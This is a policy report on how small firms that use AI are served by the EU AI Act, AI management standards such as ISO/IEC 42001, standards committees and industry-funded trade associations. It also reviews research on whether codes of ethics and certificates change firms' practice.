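The evaluator METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time, and most of the tasks involve software. At that rate, task length grew almost sixfold in the roughly nine months between the start of the enquiry on EN 18286 and its publication. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, just before the Commission's first deadline, and up to 27 hours by November 2026.

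Some rules will stay useful longer than others. Keeping a record of errors will make sense however good models become. A rule that a person must check every answer works for a tool that drafts ten letters a day, but not for an agent that takes hundreds of steps overnight.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to agents because it assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked. A second version, with better models and oversight, performed much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

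Today's models would probably do better, but a shopkeeper should still worry that the same system did well in one place and badly in another. A supplier's tests before sale may reveal little about how an agent will behave in a particular shop.

*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, accepts that standards are often slow compared with AI but argues that they can be more responsive than regulation. In the EU, however, legislators postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

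### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a deployer

ISO/IEC 42001, first published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI. The European edition, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size.

A firm that adopts the standard decides which of its AI uses to cover, writes a policy and assigns responsibility to named people. It assesses the risks to itself and the possible effects on other people and society. It then compares its safeguards with a list of 38 safeguards and justifies any it leaves out. After that, it must keep records, audit itself at planned intervals, have its managers review the results and fix any problems.

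The letting agency's one-page procedure would supply some of the evidence, such as the log of chatbot errors. The internal audit would be harder, because auditors are supposed to be impartial. In a firm of 20, the same office manager may have set up the chatbot, written its rules and read its conversations.

A firm can follow the standard without getting a certificate. If it wants one, it pays a certification company, which quotes for each firm individually, so there is no official price. The rules for a similar certificate, ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, start from about seven days of an auditor's time for a firm with 16 to 25 staff, and the auditor returns for a shorter check in each of the next two years. The estimate below uses the same number of days for the AI certificate and assumes that an auditor costs £1,000 a day and staff time costs £40 an hour. The staff hours are rough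 guesses.

| Item | Assumed work | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| First audit | 7 days | £7,000 |
| Two yearly checks | About 2.3 days each | £4,700 |
| Staff time to set up the system | 200 hours | £8,000 |
| Staff time to maintain it | 60 hours in each of the next two years | £4,800 |
| Total | | £24,500 |

This comes to about £8,200 a year, or £410 per employee. With half the auditor's days and half the staff hours, the firm would still pay about £4,100 a year, which is close to the average cost of Cyber Essentials for a firm of this size. An audit against the Canadian standard CAN/DGSI 101:2025 is far cheaper.

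ISO's annual survey of certificates breaks them down by country and industry but not by firm size, so it doesn't show how many small firms hold ISO/IEC 42001. The share of small firms that do is probably well below 1%. After 12 years of government backing, Cyber Essentials has reached only about 7% of UK firms with 10 to 49 employees. ISO/IEC 42001 is newer and probably more expensive, and few customers ask for it. Most of the small firms that hold it are probably software suppliers that need to reassure a bank or a hospital.

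An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also won't satisfy the AI Act. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that large US technology companies wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the Act's quality management standard. The resulting dispute delayed work on that standard by more than a year. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the group that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act concerns products. The Commission added that ISO uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and rights. EN 18286 now serves as the Act's quality management standard. A small supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore have to do further work to sell a high-risk product in the EU.

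### Who sits on the European committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official count of JTC 21's members by type, so it searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part. The last row below shows what remains after subtracting the member types it counted.

| Whom they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
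| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft and IBM had four representatives each, and together they had more than half as many as all of civil society. But over half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which seemed to send only one person.

These figures are rough. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so at least a quarter are missing from the count. The count may also overstate the share of consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, although the group sees no reason to expect bias in who reported their membership online.

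The count also doesn't separate small companies from large ones. Some of the consultancies may be tiny, but consultants who sell help with standards can profit from complicated ones, unlike a café that has to follow them. UK figures suggest that smaller businesses may have some presence. BSI's committee on AI had 89 members, with over half from industry and about a quarter from large corporations. That leaves perhaps another quarter from other businesses, though probably few of these only use AI.

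Large companies have another advantage because they can join the national body in every country where they have an office. One unnamed expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Formal participation is also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee said that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards.

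The Commission accepts that industry has a majority and calls this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also says that civil society is better represented than in work on other safety laws. CEN-CENELEC describes participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation and points to the committee's Task Group Inclusiveness, whose *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to help more people take part.

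Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. After Corporate Europe Observatory complained, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the European Commission oversees the process. The Commission replied that seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as observers. It also requires a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC have helped small businesses and others take part. But it had told Corporate Europe Observatory, in answer to an earlier request, that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts came from, so it cannot count the small firms taking part.

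Most small firms have little reason to send anyone to a standards committee. A representative who spent two days a month on a standard that took three years would give it 72 working days, and every competitor would benefit from the result. As Olson's theory predicts, the firms that take part tend to be those big enough for their own share of the benefit to justify the effort.

### What have small-business representatives won?

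Small firms are represented in European standards work mainly through Small Business Standards, an association with 22 member associations. EU law gives it the right to take part, and the EU helps to fund it, but it has no vote. Its *SBS Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 75 experts on 290 committees and working groups, or about four per expert.

In 2025 the association's experts carried out 93 "SME Compatibility Tests", which assess whether a standard suits small firms. A new version of the test gives more weight to the cost of compliance and flags serious flaws in otherwise acceptable drafts. However, none of the association's four main technical achievements that year concerned AI; they covered radio equipment, building data, breathing apparatus, and windows and doors.

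The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, represents Small Business Standards on the board of ETSI, a third European standards body. There it helped secure the right of groups such as Small Business Standards to be informed and to comment at every stage of a standards request. This right is of limited use for the AI Act because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission left ETSI out of its request for standards to support the Act.

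Small Business Standards wanted AI standards sooner, but without reducing small firms' involvement. CEN and CENELEC prioritised speed in October 2025 by giving six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry goes well, in which case comments from the enquiry are held for the next edition. Small Business Standards' experts must apply their compatibility test during the enquiry, so they could find that a draft would cost small firms too much and still see it published unchanged. CEN-CENELEC says it consulted the officially recognised interest groups, which include Small Business Standards, before deciding.

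In its *SBS Position Paper on the Evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2024), Small Business Standards called the main EU law on standards "fit for purpose" and asked governments to apply it fully. The association has a reason to defend the law, which gives it its official role, but it also sees more of the committees' work than most critics do.

The ICC argues that international standards lower barriers by giving a firm one way to satisfy customers and regulators in many countries, and it wants regional standards to match them as closely as possible. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that international standards mostly help companies that operate in several countries. Shrishak is probably right about small deployers, since a letting agency with one office, for example,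 gains little from a standard that is also accepted in Japan.

Associations may achieve more by explaining standards than by writing them. The ICC thinks practical guides are best developed outside the formal process, where nobody has to negotiate every word. In 2025 Small Business Standards published a simplified guide to the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, with examples for smaller businesses. A similar guide to ISO/IEC 42001 would help a small firm use the parts it needs without paying for a certificate.

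### What does the AI Act require of a small deployer?

Small-business groups have had more success influencing the AI Act itself than its standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force in July 2026. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the app developers' trade association ACT, says the Omnibus addresses several of its members' concerns about burdens on small companies. Large companies also wanted the rules delayed, so small-business groups can't claim all the credit.

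Most of the concessions help companies that supply AI. Small and medium suppliers of high-risk systems can use a simpler form for technical documentation. Those without partner or linked companies can also follow a simpler version of the quality management rules, an option previously limited to micro firms. Neither concession helps firms that only use AI.

The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer has no minimum size. It covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act also applies to firms outside the EU if people use their AI system's output there, so it might cover a Cornish guesthouse whose chatbot answers a customer in Paris.

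| Part of the Act | What it does | What the Omnibus changed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Deployers must help staff to understand the AI they use | Firms no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy | In force |
| Duties for deployers of high-risk systems (Article 26) | Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and keep its logs | Postponed the start by 16 months for uses such as recruitment | Starts in December 2027 for those uses |
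| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | Authorities presume that a high-risk system complies if it follows the listed standards | The Commission must also request standards that combine the Act with product safety law | CEN-CENELEC has published the first standard |
| Support for small firms (Article 62) | Governments must offer training and advice, and help small firms to take part in standards work | Nothing | In force |
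| Voluntary codes (Article 95) | The EU and governments encourage codes for systems that are not high-risk | Extended attention to firms just above SME size | In force, but voluntary |

The literacy duty is now easy to meet. A deployer has to take measures that suit its staff and its use of AI, but does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short association course like the one FSB and Microsoft offer in the UK would probably count. Legislators argued that the stricter duty burdened smaller firms and did not suit every kind of deployer. However, the weaker duty is easier to satisfy with a certificate of attendance, even if staff learn nothing useful.

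The high-risk rules will affect only some small deployers. A 20-person company that uses AI to screen job applicants will have to follow them from December 2027. The two-person heating-parts business whose agent buys valves by mistake probably will not, because agents are not automatically high-risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. The harmonised standards therefore do not cover some of the AI that could do a small firm the most damage.

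Voluntary codes could fill this gap. Article 95 allows organisations that represent deployers to write them, so a letting agents' association could draft one that limits what its members' chatbots and AI agents may do. But signing such a code gives a firm no presumption of conformity, and the Act does not penalise firms that ignore it, so the association would have to persuade its members to do the work of following it.

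Article 62 could help small firms get a say in the standards, but telling them about a committee, as a government can, doesn't necessarily make it worth their time to attend. Paying a firm for its 72 days, or paying its association to send someone who knows the trade, would do more.

### Can the UK make AI auditors more trustworthy?

The value of a certificate depends on how well the auditor checks the firm. In June 2026, the UK government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, to improve these checks. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), the consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) had proposed that such a group start with a voluntary code of ethics for auditors. It also planned work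 on the skills auditors need and the information they should be able to see.

A professional code could discourage auditors from being lenient with the firms that pay them, because auditors who break it could lose their membership of a professional body such as BCS. The threat is weaker than it is for solicitors, because anyone can sell AI audits without belonging to BCS. The code will matter only if customers insist on auditors who follow it.

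Better-qualified auditors will probably charge more, which would make an audit even harder for a small deployer to afford. Small firms stand to gain more if these auditors examine AI products. If an auditor spent ten days testing a booking assistant at £1,000 a day, and 2,000 cafés used it, the audit would cost £5 per café.

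## Whose interests does association guidance serve?

Small firms rarely help write AI guidance, but companies that sell AI often support it, as Microsoft and Google do with the FSB and U.S. Chamber of Commerce courses. An association that accepts this support may still give good advice, but it has a reason not to upset the company supporting it.

### What counts as capture?

Guidance is captured when a funder or dominant member has shaped it and the firms it is supposed to serve are worse off as a result. This definition excludes a guide that a supplier influenced but that still helps every café that reads it, and a guide that is bad for cafés only because its author knows nothing about them.

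Outsiders seldom see who changed a draft, so they have to judge indirectly, by asking who funds the association, who writes its guidance, and who bears the burden of following it. Funding and authorship only show who had an opportunity to shape the guidance. The burden is more direct evidence of whom the guidance favours, but it is no sign of capture if it falls on whoever is best placed to bear it, as when a letting agency has to read its own chatbot's conversations because nobody else will.

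A group is captured when it speaks for small firms but favours a large company that funds it. Open lobbying for members is different, because everyone knows whom FSB represents when it asks for stricter rules on AI companies than on its own members. Rick Lane, a former lobbyist who had recently helped activists fighting Google, told The Intercept (2018) why a large company might want a group that speaks for small firms: lawmakers are not much moved to hear that a policy will hurt Google and Amazon, but they may listen if it will hurt startups.

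Opponents of large technology companies do this too. Walmart, Oracle and a shopping-mall owner secretly funded a "grassroots" campaign against Amazon, according to a Wall Street Journal report that GeekWire summarised.

### Who pays the Connected Commerce Council?

The Connected Commerce Council is a US non-profit that promotes small businesses' access to digital tools. It claimed more than 10,000 small-business members in a letter to Congress (Connected Commerce Council, 2020). CNBC reported in March 2022 that Google and Amazon funded the group, according to the Sherbrooke Record's *How Google and Amazon bankrolled a 'grassroots' activist group* (2022).

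The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025) points out that 3C lists both companies as funders and partners. But at least one member did not know about Google's role until a Washington Post reporter called, according to a story that the Daily Herald reprinted. 3C's president, Jake Ward, told the Post that the group represented thousands of small businesses and added, "We are not, and will not work for, Big Tech."

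It is also unclear how many members 3C has. In 2022 it claimed to represent 15,000 small businesses. That year it published a directory of 5,000 members, which it later removed. Many of the firms listed told Politico that they did not belong to the group.

Google and Amazon still fund 3C. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) includes 3C among the groups that receive the largest contributions from its US policy team. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) includes it among those that received at least $10,000. Neither company discloses the exact amount, so these lists don't show how much 3C depends on them. Amazon says it may disagree with some of the groups it supports, but believes its support "will help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests".

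A group's presence on these lists is weak evidence that a funder controls it. Google also funds the American Civil Liberties Union and the digital-rights group Access Now, and neither speaks for Google.

The best evidence of how 3C and Google work together comes from a campaign against a California privacy bill. In April 2025 Google emailed small-business owners and asked them to sign a petition against the bill, which would have required browsers to offer users an automatic way to tell websites not to share their data. The petition carried 3C's name but not Google's, and Google had taken no public position on the bill. The bill's author learned of the emails from a reporter.

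Google had emailed small firms about a similar bill the year before. One recipient, Bianca Blomquist of the advocacy group Small Business Majority, was on a mailing list for firms that had taken part in Google's training programme. A free course can therefore give a supplier a list of small firms to recruit for its lobbying, even if the teaching is sound.

Some small firms did share Google's view. 3C presented two Californian owners who opposed the bill, one of whom worried about no longer being able to send discounts to customers who opted out. The Markup also found no record that Google had paid 3C to lobby on its behalf in California. But a petition is poor evidence of what small firms think when the company that benefits from it circulates it and leaves its own name off. Blomquist said owners often sign such petitions without understanding the legislation.

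### Who pays ACT?

ACT, the app developers' trade association, says it represents more than 5,000 small software and device companies. After Bloomberg reported on its close financial ties to Apple in 2022, ACT confirmed that Apple had provided more than half of its sponsorship revenue in 2020, according to Gizmodo's *Apple's Quietly Funding an 'Astroturf Lobbying Group' Claiming to Represent App Developers*. ACT's total sponsorship revenue that year was an estimated $9 million. Bloomberg's sources put Apple's share far above half, but ACT did not confirm this.

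ACT rejected the suggestion that it was a front for Apple. Its executives told Bloomberg that they considered their largest funder's views but did not take its instructions. A spokesperson, Karen Groppe, told Gizmodo that "our members drive the organization's policy and legislative agenda". The following year, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl filed a complaint alleging that ACT's entry in the EU's register of lobbyists was misleading.

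Later disclosures show that Apple is still involved with ACT and that other large companies contribute to it. In 2022 ACT described Apple as a sponsor, not a member, but Apple's *Public Policy Advocacy* page lists ACT among the trade associations the company "belonged to" in 2025. Google's and Amazon's lists for that year also include ACT.

Apple's interests can conflict with those of ACT's members. Epic, the maker of the game Fortnite, sued Apple over its control of app sales on the iPhone and its commission on in-app purchases. ACT's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2022) supported Apple. ACT argued that if Apple lost the commission, Apple would recover the money in ways that hurt small developers, for example by raising its $99 annual fee, charging for each download or making its own competing apps.

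This argument is plausible for some members. A developer whose app is free pays only the $99 and benefits from a system in which larger companies pay commission. But a developer who earns $50,000 a year from subscriptions could owe Apple $7,500 at a 15% rate, and might prefer to pay a higher fee instead. ACT described the first kind of developer to the court and barely indicated that the second kind might disagree. It declared that nobody had given money intended to fund the brief, but did not mention Apple's sponsorship of ACT when describing its interest in the case.

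### Who writes the texts?

The second test gives mixed results for both groups. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found in *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries* that at least six of 3C's key staff or consultants had worked for Google, Amazon or other groups that the two companies funded. (Fortune (2016) reported that the watchdog, then called the Google Transparency Project, would not say who funded it.) But five of the six board members on 3C's staff page come from businesses such as a plumbing company and a maker of tassel jewellery. A board can set an organisation's direction without writing its policy papers, so the board's makeup doesn't show who chose 3C's position on AI.

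ACT says it developed its AI framework with its small-business members, but those members are mostly technology firms. A company that builds apps may want different rules from a café that uses apps.

### On whom do the frameworks place the burden?

ACT's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* divides responsibility for AI among everyone from the developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) to the people who use the finished product. It gives all developers six duties, such as giving deployers enough information to judge a tool's quality. Foundation model developers have two more, which are to assess and document bias and safety problems in the model, and to explain how to adapt it and what could go wrong.

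ACT's framework gives a deployer eight duties, the same number as a foundation model developer. They include following the developer's instructions, writing rules for how staff may use the tool, making sure that a person can override automated decisions, and explaining to customers how the AI performs. End users have five more, such as checking output before acting on it and reporting errors to the developer. An upholsterer who works alone is both deployer and user, and so has 13 duties.

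That comparison makes ACT look harsher on small firms than it is. The upholsterer could check a letter in a minute, whereas it could take a team of engineers years to meet just one of the developer's duties, putting safety first from the earliest stages of design. ACT also acknowledges that smaller organisations find it harder to manage AI risks, and recommends giving responsibility to those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk. This principle often favours small deployers over the companies that fund ACT.

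ACT's recommendations for regulation are much more lenient on everyone. It wants requirements on small developers and users to depend on "demonstrated harms". Legislators would then have to wait until AI agents had cost small firms' customers money before making rules about the agents. ACT also wants oversight to be proportionate to demonstrated harms, and does not limit this recommendation to small firms. If legislators applied it to frontier developers, they could do little about harms that have not yet happened, such as a model helping someone build a weapon.

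The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents technology companies in general and does not claim to speak for small firms. Cate Burgan of MeriTalk describes ITI's 11-page AI Accountability Framework, which sets out seven practices for developers and deployers. Three of them are mainly for developers: testing frontier models before release, using accurate and secure training data, and building security into the product. A letting agency could follow some of the others, such as telling tenants that they are talking to AI, but it would struggle to appoint an AI risk officer.

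According to ITI, companies already follow these practices. This makes the framework realistic, but ITI is asking its members for little that is new. If legislators "build on" the framework, as ITI suggests, large developers would already be close to compliance, while a small firm would be starting almost from nothing.

3C's main AI publication for policymakers has no comparable list of duties. On its *AI at Work* site, 3C sets out five policy guidelines, none of which assigns a duty to model developers: consistency, proportionality, flexibility, accessibility and innovation. 3C also reports there that 82% of small businesses using AI have gained revenue, whereas most recent adopters in FSB's survey had seen no change. The small firm that 3C features sells bags for breast pumps and uses AI tools from Google and Amazon.

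The table sorts ITI's practices according to who could carry them out, since ITI addresses them to developers and deployers together.

| Group | Duties for model developers | Duties for firms that use AI | Message to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Document safety problems and explain the model's limits | Follow instructions, write rules for staff, let a person override decisions | Regulate small firms only for demonstrated harms, and pass a national framework |
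| ITI | Test frontier models, use good data, build in security | Assess risks, label AI, train staff, appoint a risk officer | Build on what companies already do |
| 3C | None in its five guidelines | None in its five guidelines | Override state AI laws with one national framework |

### What do they tell legislators?

Both small-business groups want a national AI law in the United States to replace the growing number of state laws. ACT argues that small firms without compliance staff can't keep track of them all, and that legislators should first consider how existing law applies to AI. A December 2025 White House executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would override conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. 3C supported the order, and ACT welcomed the recommendations that followed.

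Companies that sell in every state, including Google and Amazon, would save the most from a national law. It would also help an online shop with customers across the country. A café with one location follows only its own state's law, so it would gain little unless the national law were weaker or clearer.

But a group can hold this view without Google's money. NAW (2026), a US association of wholesalers, also makes a single federal standard its priority, and it is on neither Google's nor Amazon's 2025 list. NAW points out that a distributor with branches in twelve states may have to apply twelve sets of rules to the same technology. (It wrote the brief with the AI Applied Consortium, which may have interests of its own.) So we can infer little from 3C's support for a national law about whether Google and Amazon influence it.

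In its *RFI Response*, a submission to the White House science office, 3C objects to state rules that it says would make small firms pay for outside audits when they use AI to screen job applicants. It is reasonable for a small-business group to oppose such rules, but 3C's example, Colorado, seems badly chosen, because the state's 2024 act let deployers assess their own systems and exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees.

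3C also objects to audits of the AI developer, on the grounds that they would make tools more expensive. That argument is much weaker, because the cost of auditing a widely used product is tiny when spread across the firms that use it, and small firms would get an independent check that they cannot do themselves.

3C also opposes making developers list the copyrighted works they train on, again because of the cost. Some small firms would benefit from such a list. The bag company, for example, might want to know if a developer had trained on its product photographs. On both questions, 3C presents a cost to developers as a cost to small firms and leaves out what small firms would gain.

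### The case for taking suppliers' money

Suppliers know things about AI that associations don't. A café association probably has nobody who understands how someone can trick an AI agent with an email, whereas a company that builds agents sees many attacks. Frontier developers paid for the Frontier Model Forum's warning about the "lethal trifecta" of agent abilities, which is some of the most useful advice available to a small firm.

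Suppliers' money also keeps guidance free. Suppose an association with 1,000 members gets £50,000 a year from an AI company to produce guides and run courses. To replace that money, it would have to charge each member £50 more a year. Firms that already find membership expensive might leave, and would then get no guidance from the association.

Both developers and deployers also want AI to work properly. A guesthouse that loses money through its chatbot's mistakes may cancel its subscription. Advice to check answers, train staff and keep a record of errors helps both.

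Working with a supplier does not have to keep an association from speaking out. FSB partners with Microsoft but demands disclosure and liability rules that would impose some costs on the company if the government adopted them.

This is a good defence of most everyday guidance, and none of the evidence about 3C or ACT shows a funder removing a safety warning from a guide for small firms. The defence is weaker where the supplier and the small firm want different things. A supplier gains when firms use AI more, so it has little reason to tell a firm to wait a year, buy a rival's product or cancel an agent that saves less time than it takes to supervise. An association that depends on the supplier might never raise these subjects, and its members would have no way of noticing.

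### How could anyone tell capture from agreement?

Advice that costs the funder money is the most useful evidence of an association's independence. Suppose 1,000 members each pay an AI company £25 a month for an agent, or £300,000 a year in total. If their association recommends a cheaper assistant that only drafts messages, and a fifth of them switch to a rival's at £10 a month, the company loses £60,000 a year. An association that gives this advice while the company sponsors it is probably independent. If it never gives such advice, it might be captured, or it might honestly think the agent is worth the money.

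By this standard, ACT's framework offers some evidence of independence, because in it ACT asks foundation model developers to document their models' problems. The evidence is modest, since many large developers already publish such documents. 3C's AI proposals include no such request, and developers would save money directly if its objections to audits and disclosure succeeded. Together with the petition that Google circulated, this makes it more likely than not that 3C's lobbying tends to favour its funders, though it doesn't show that Google or Amazon dictated any of that lobbying.

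Members' own views would be better evidence. An association could ask a random sample of its members whether developers should have to pay for outside audits, after giving them the arguments on both sides. If most said no, 3C's position would appear to represent members honestly. ACT could survey its members about Apple's commission in the same way and report the answers of developers who pay it separately from those of developers who don't.

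Researchers could also compare the guides of associations that take AI companies' money with those of associations that don't. They could count how many guides in each group warn firms against particular uses, how many compare rival products and how many explain how to cancel. But AI companies may choose to fund associations that already agree with them, so a difference between the groups wouldn't prove that the money caused it. Researchers would learn more by comparing the same associations' guides from before and after the funding began, to see whether the warnings disappeared.

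## Do firms that adopt AI guidance change their practice?

Small firms can adopt good AI guidance without changing their practice. A letting agency, for example, can download a model AI policy, add its own name and display an association's badge in one afternoon, while its chatbot continues to quote the wrong notice period. Sociologists have studied this kind of symbolic adoption since the 1970s.

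### Rules that nobody follows and rules that don't work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many policies and procedures because other people consider them proper. These make an organisation look competent and help it survive, whether or not they improve its work. They can also protect it against negligence claims, because courts share many of these expectations about what a responsible organisation should have.

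General rules often fit badly with the details of the work, so organisations keep the rule on paper and let staff do whatever gets the job done. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. It gives managers a reason not to inspect the work, since an inspection would show that staff don't follow the rule. Outsiders such as accreditors and boards of trustees often go along with it by taking credentials at face value. A trade association that awards AI badges might do the same, because it would gain little from discovering that badge holders ignore the code.

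Decoupling isn't necessarily fraud. Meyer and Rowan think people in such organisations often act in good faith and solve problems informally. An upholsterer who copied an AI policy and never reread it may still check every email before sending it. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good overall.

They expect tighter control where customers can easily judge the results. Customers will soon tell a café if its opening hours are wrong, but a letting agency may never find out that it gave someone the wrong notice period.

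A firm can also follow its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that this gap between means and ends is now more common than the gap between policy and practice, and more damaging. Organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies say, even when it is unclear whether doing so works.

The letting agency's one-page procedure, under which an assistant reads 20 chatbot conversations a week, could fail in both ways. If the assistant stops after a month, the agency has a policy that nobody carries out. The assistant might also read all 20 every week but not know the law on notice periods, in which case tenants would still get wrong answers even though the agency was following its policy.

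Even an assistant who knows the law would miss many errors. If the chatbot has 100 conversations a week and one of them contains a serious error, somebody who reads 20 of them has a one-in-five chance of seeing it, and would take five weeks on average to find the first error.

An inspector who checked the log would catch an assistant who had stopped reading the chatbot's conversations, but would find nothing wrong with one who read them diligently without knowing the law. Bromley and Powell warn that organisations in this position tend to add more structure, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main work. The agency might, for example, read 40 conversations a week when it would do better to pay a lawyer once to write the chatbot's answer on notice periods.

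Wijen (2014) argues in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that this problem is most common where it is hard to observe what people do, what causes what, and what results. Much of small firms' AI use fits that description. If an employee drafts a letter with ChatGPT and the letter contains a mistake, the owner may never learn about the mistake or ChatGPT's part in it.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

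The easiest thing an association can do is give people a code to read. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, describes its code as a basis for ethical decision making. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading it affects software developers.

The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, heard that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others heard only that the company had strong ethical standards.

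Participants then considered 11 situations, mostly adapted from real dilemmas that developers had posted online, and for each one picked one of two actions or answered "unsure". In one situation, a developer with unfinished work can copy the company's data to a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Among the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code of ethics chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not.

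The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. The researchers tracked how long the students spent on the background page and whether they opened the full code. The result did not change when they excluded the two students who had not spent long enough on either.

However, the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. With 105 professionals, it could reliably detect an effect only if the code changed about 27 in every 100 people's answers, assuming opinion was evenly split. In a situation about collecting users' data, 44% of the students in the comparison group chose one of the two actions, compared with 28% of those who saw the code. That gap could be due to chance or to the code. The comparison group had also just heard about ethical standards, which probably made the two groups' answers more alike.

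The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may be better than what they would actually do under a deadline. Research on other codes is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Reading a code alone seems unlikely to have a large effect, but it could still have a small one.

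News stories may work better than codes. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cheated on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have built such software, while the other students were more willing to. This is weak evidence, because students who follow the news may also be more careful in other ways. But an association could send its members a short account of the Air Canada case along with its code at almost no cost.

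### What certificates changed

To earn a certificate, a firm has to do more than read the guidance, because an auditor usually visits. The best-known standards that firms can be certified to are ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, they cover how a firm should manage its work and leave the firm to decide what results to aim for.

Some firms get a certificate without doing everything it requires. In *Decoupling of a management standard*, Georgiev and Georgiev studied 21 ISO 9001 cases to identify the informal practices managers use to do this, though 21 cases can't show how many firms use them. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, argue that firms seeking a certificate for legitimacy may do too little to get the standard's intended benefits.

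Other researchers have found gains on average, most clearly from OHSAS 18001, a safety standard that works in much the same way. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, compared changes in injuries at certified US workplaces with changes at similar uncertified ones, using data from 1995 to 2016. They estimate that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%. Workplaces that were already safer were also more likely to get certified, which is part of why certification is a useful guide to safety.

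*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. These weak results on injuries make sense, since ISO 9001 is about quality. Matching may not have fully removed the selection effect.

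The evidence on ISO 14001 depends more on statistical adjustment. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air rules, about 4% of which were certified. In their model, certification reduced the time a facility spent breaking the rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. But the averages they report differ by only about four days a year, with certified facilities breaking the rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%.

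The model produces a larger effect because it adjusts for which facilities joined. For example, those with middling compliance records were the most likely to get certified. The adjustment is reasonable, but it accounts for most of the estimated benefit. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's 11.4% figure for all facilities, since almost all facilities were uncertified.

The same two researchers found in *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The gains may be concentrated among the worst polluters. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu found that among US makers of transport equipment, the certificate reduced on-site toxic releases only at the 10% of sites that released the most. It did not reduce the manufacturers' off-site toxic releases.

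These results are better than those for Responsible Care, whose compulsory audits had no discernible effect on emissions. This may be because employers pay for injuries, and regulators can punish a factory that breaks clean air rules. Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits discourage deliberate violations, while a management system helps a firm find rules it didn't know it was breaking. Small firms that use AI probably make most of their mistakes out of ignorance, so a management system might help them.

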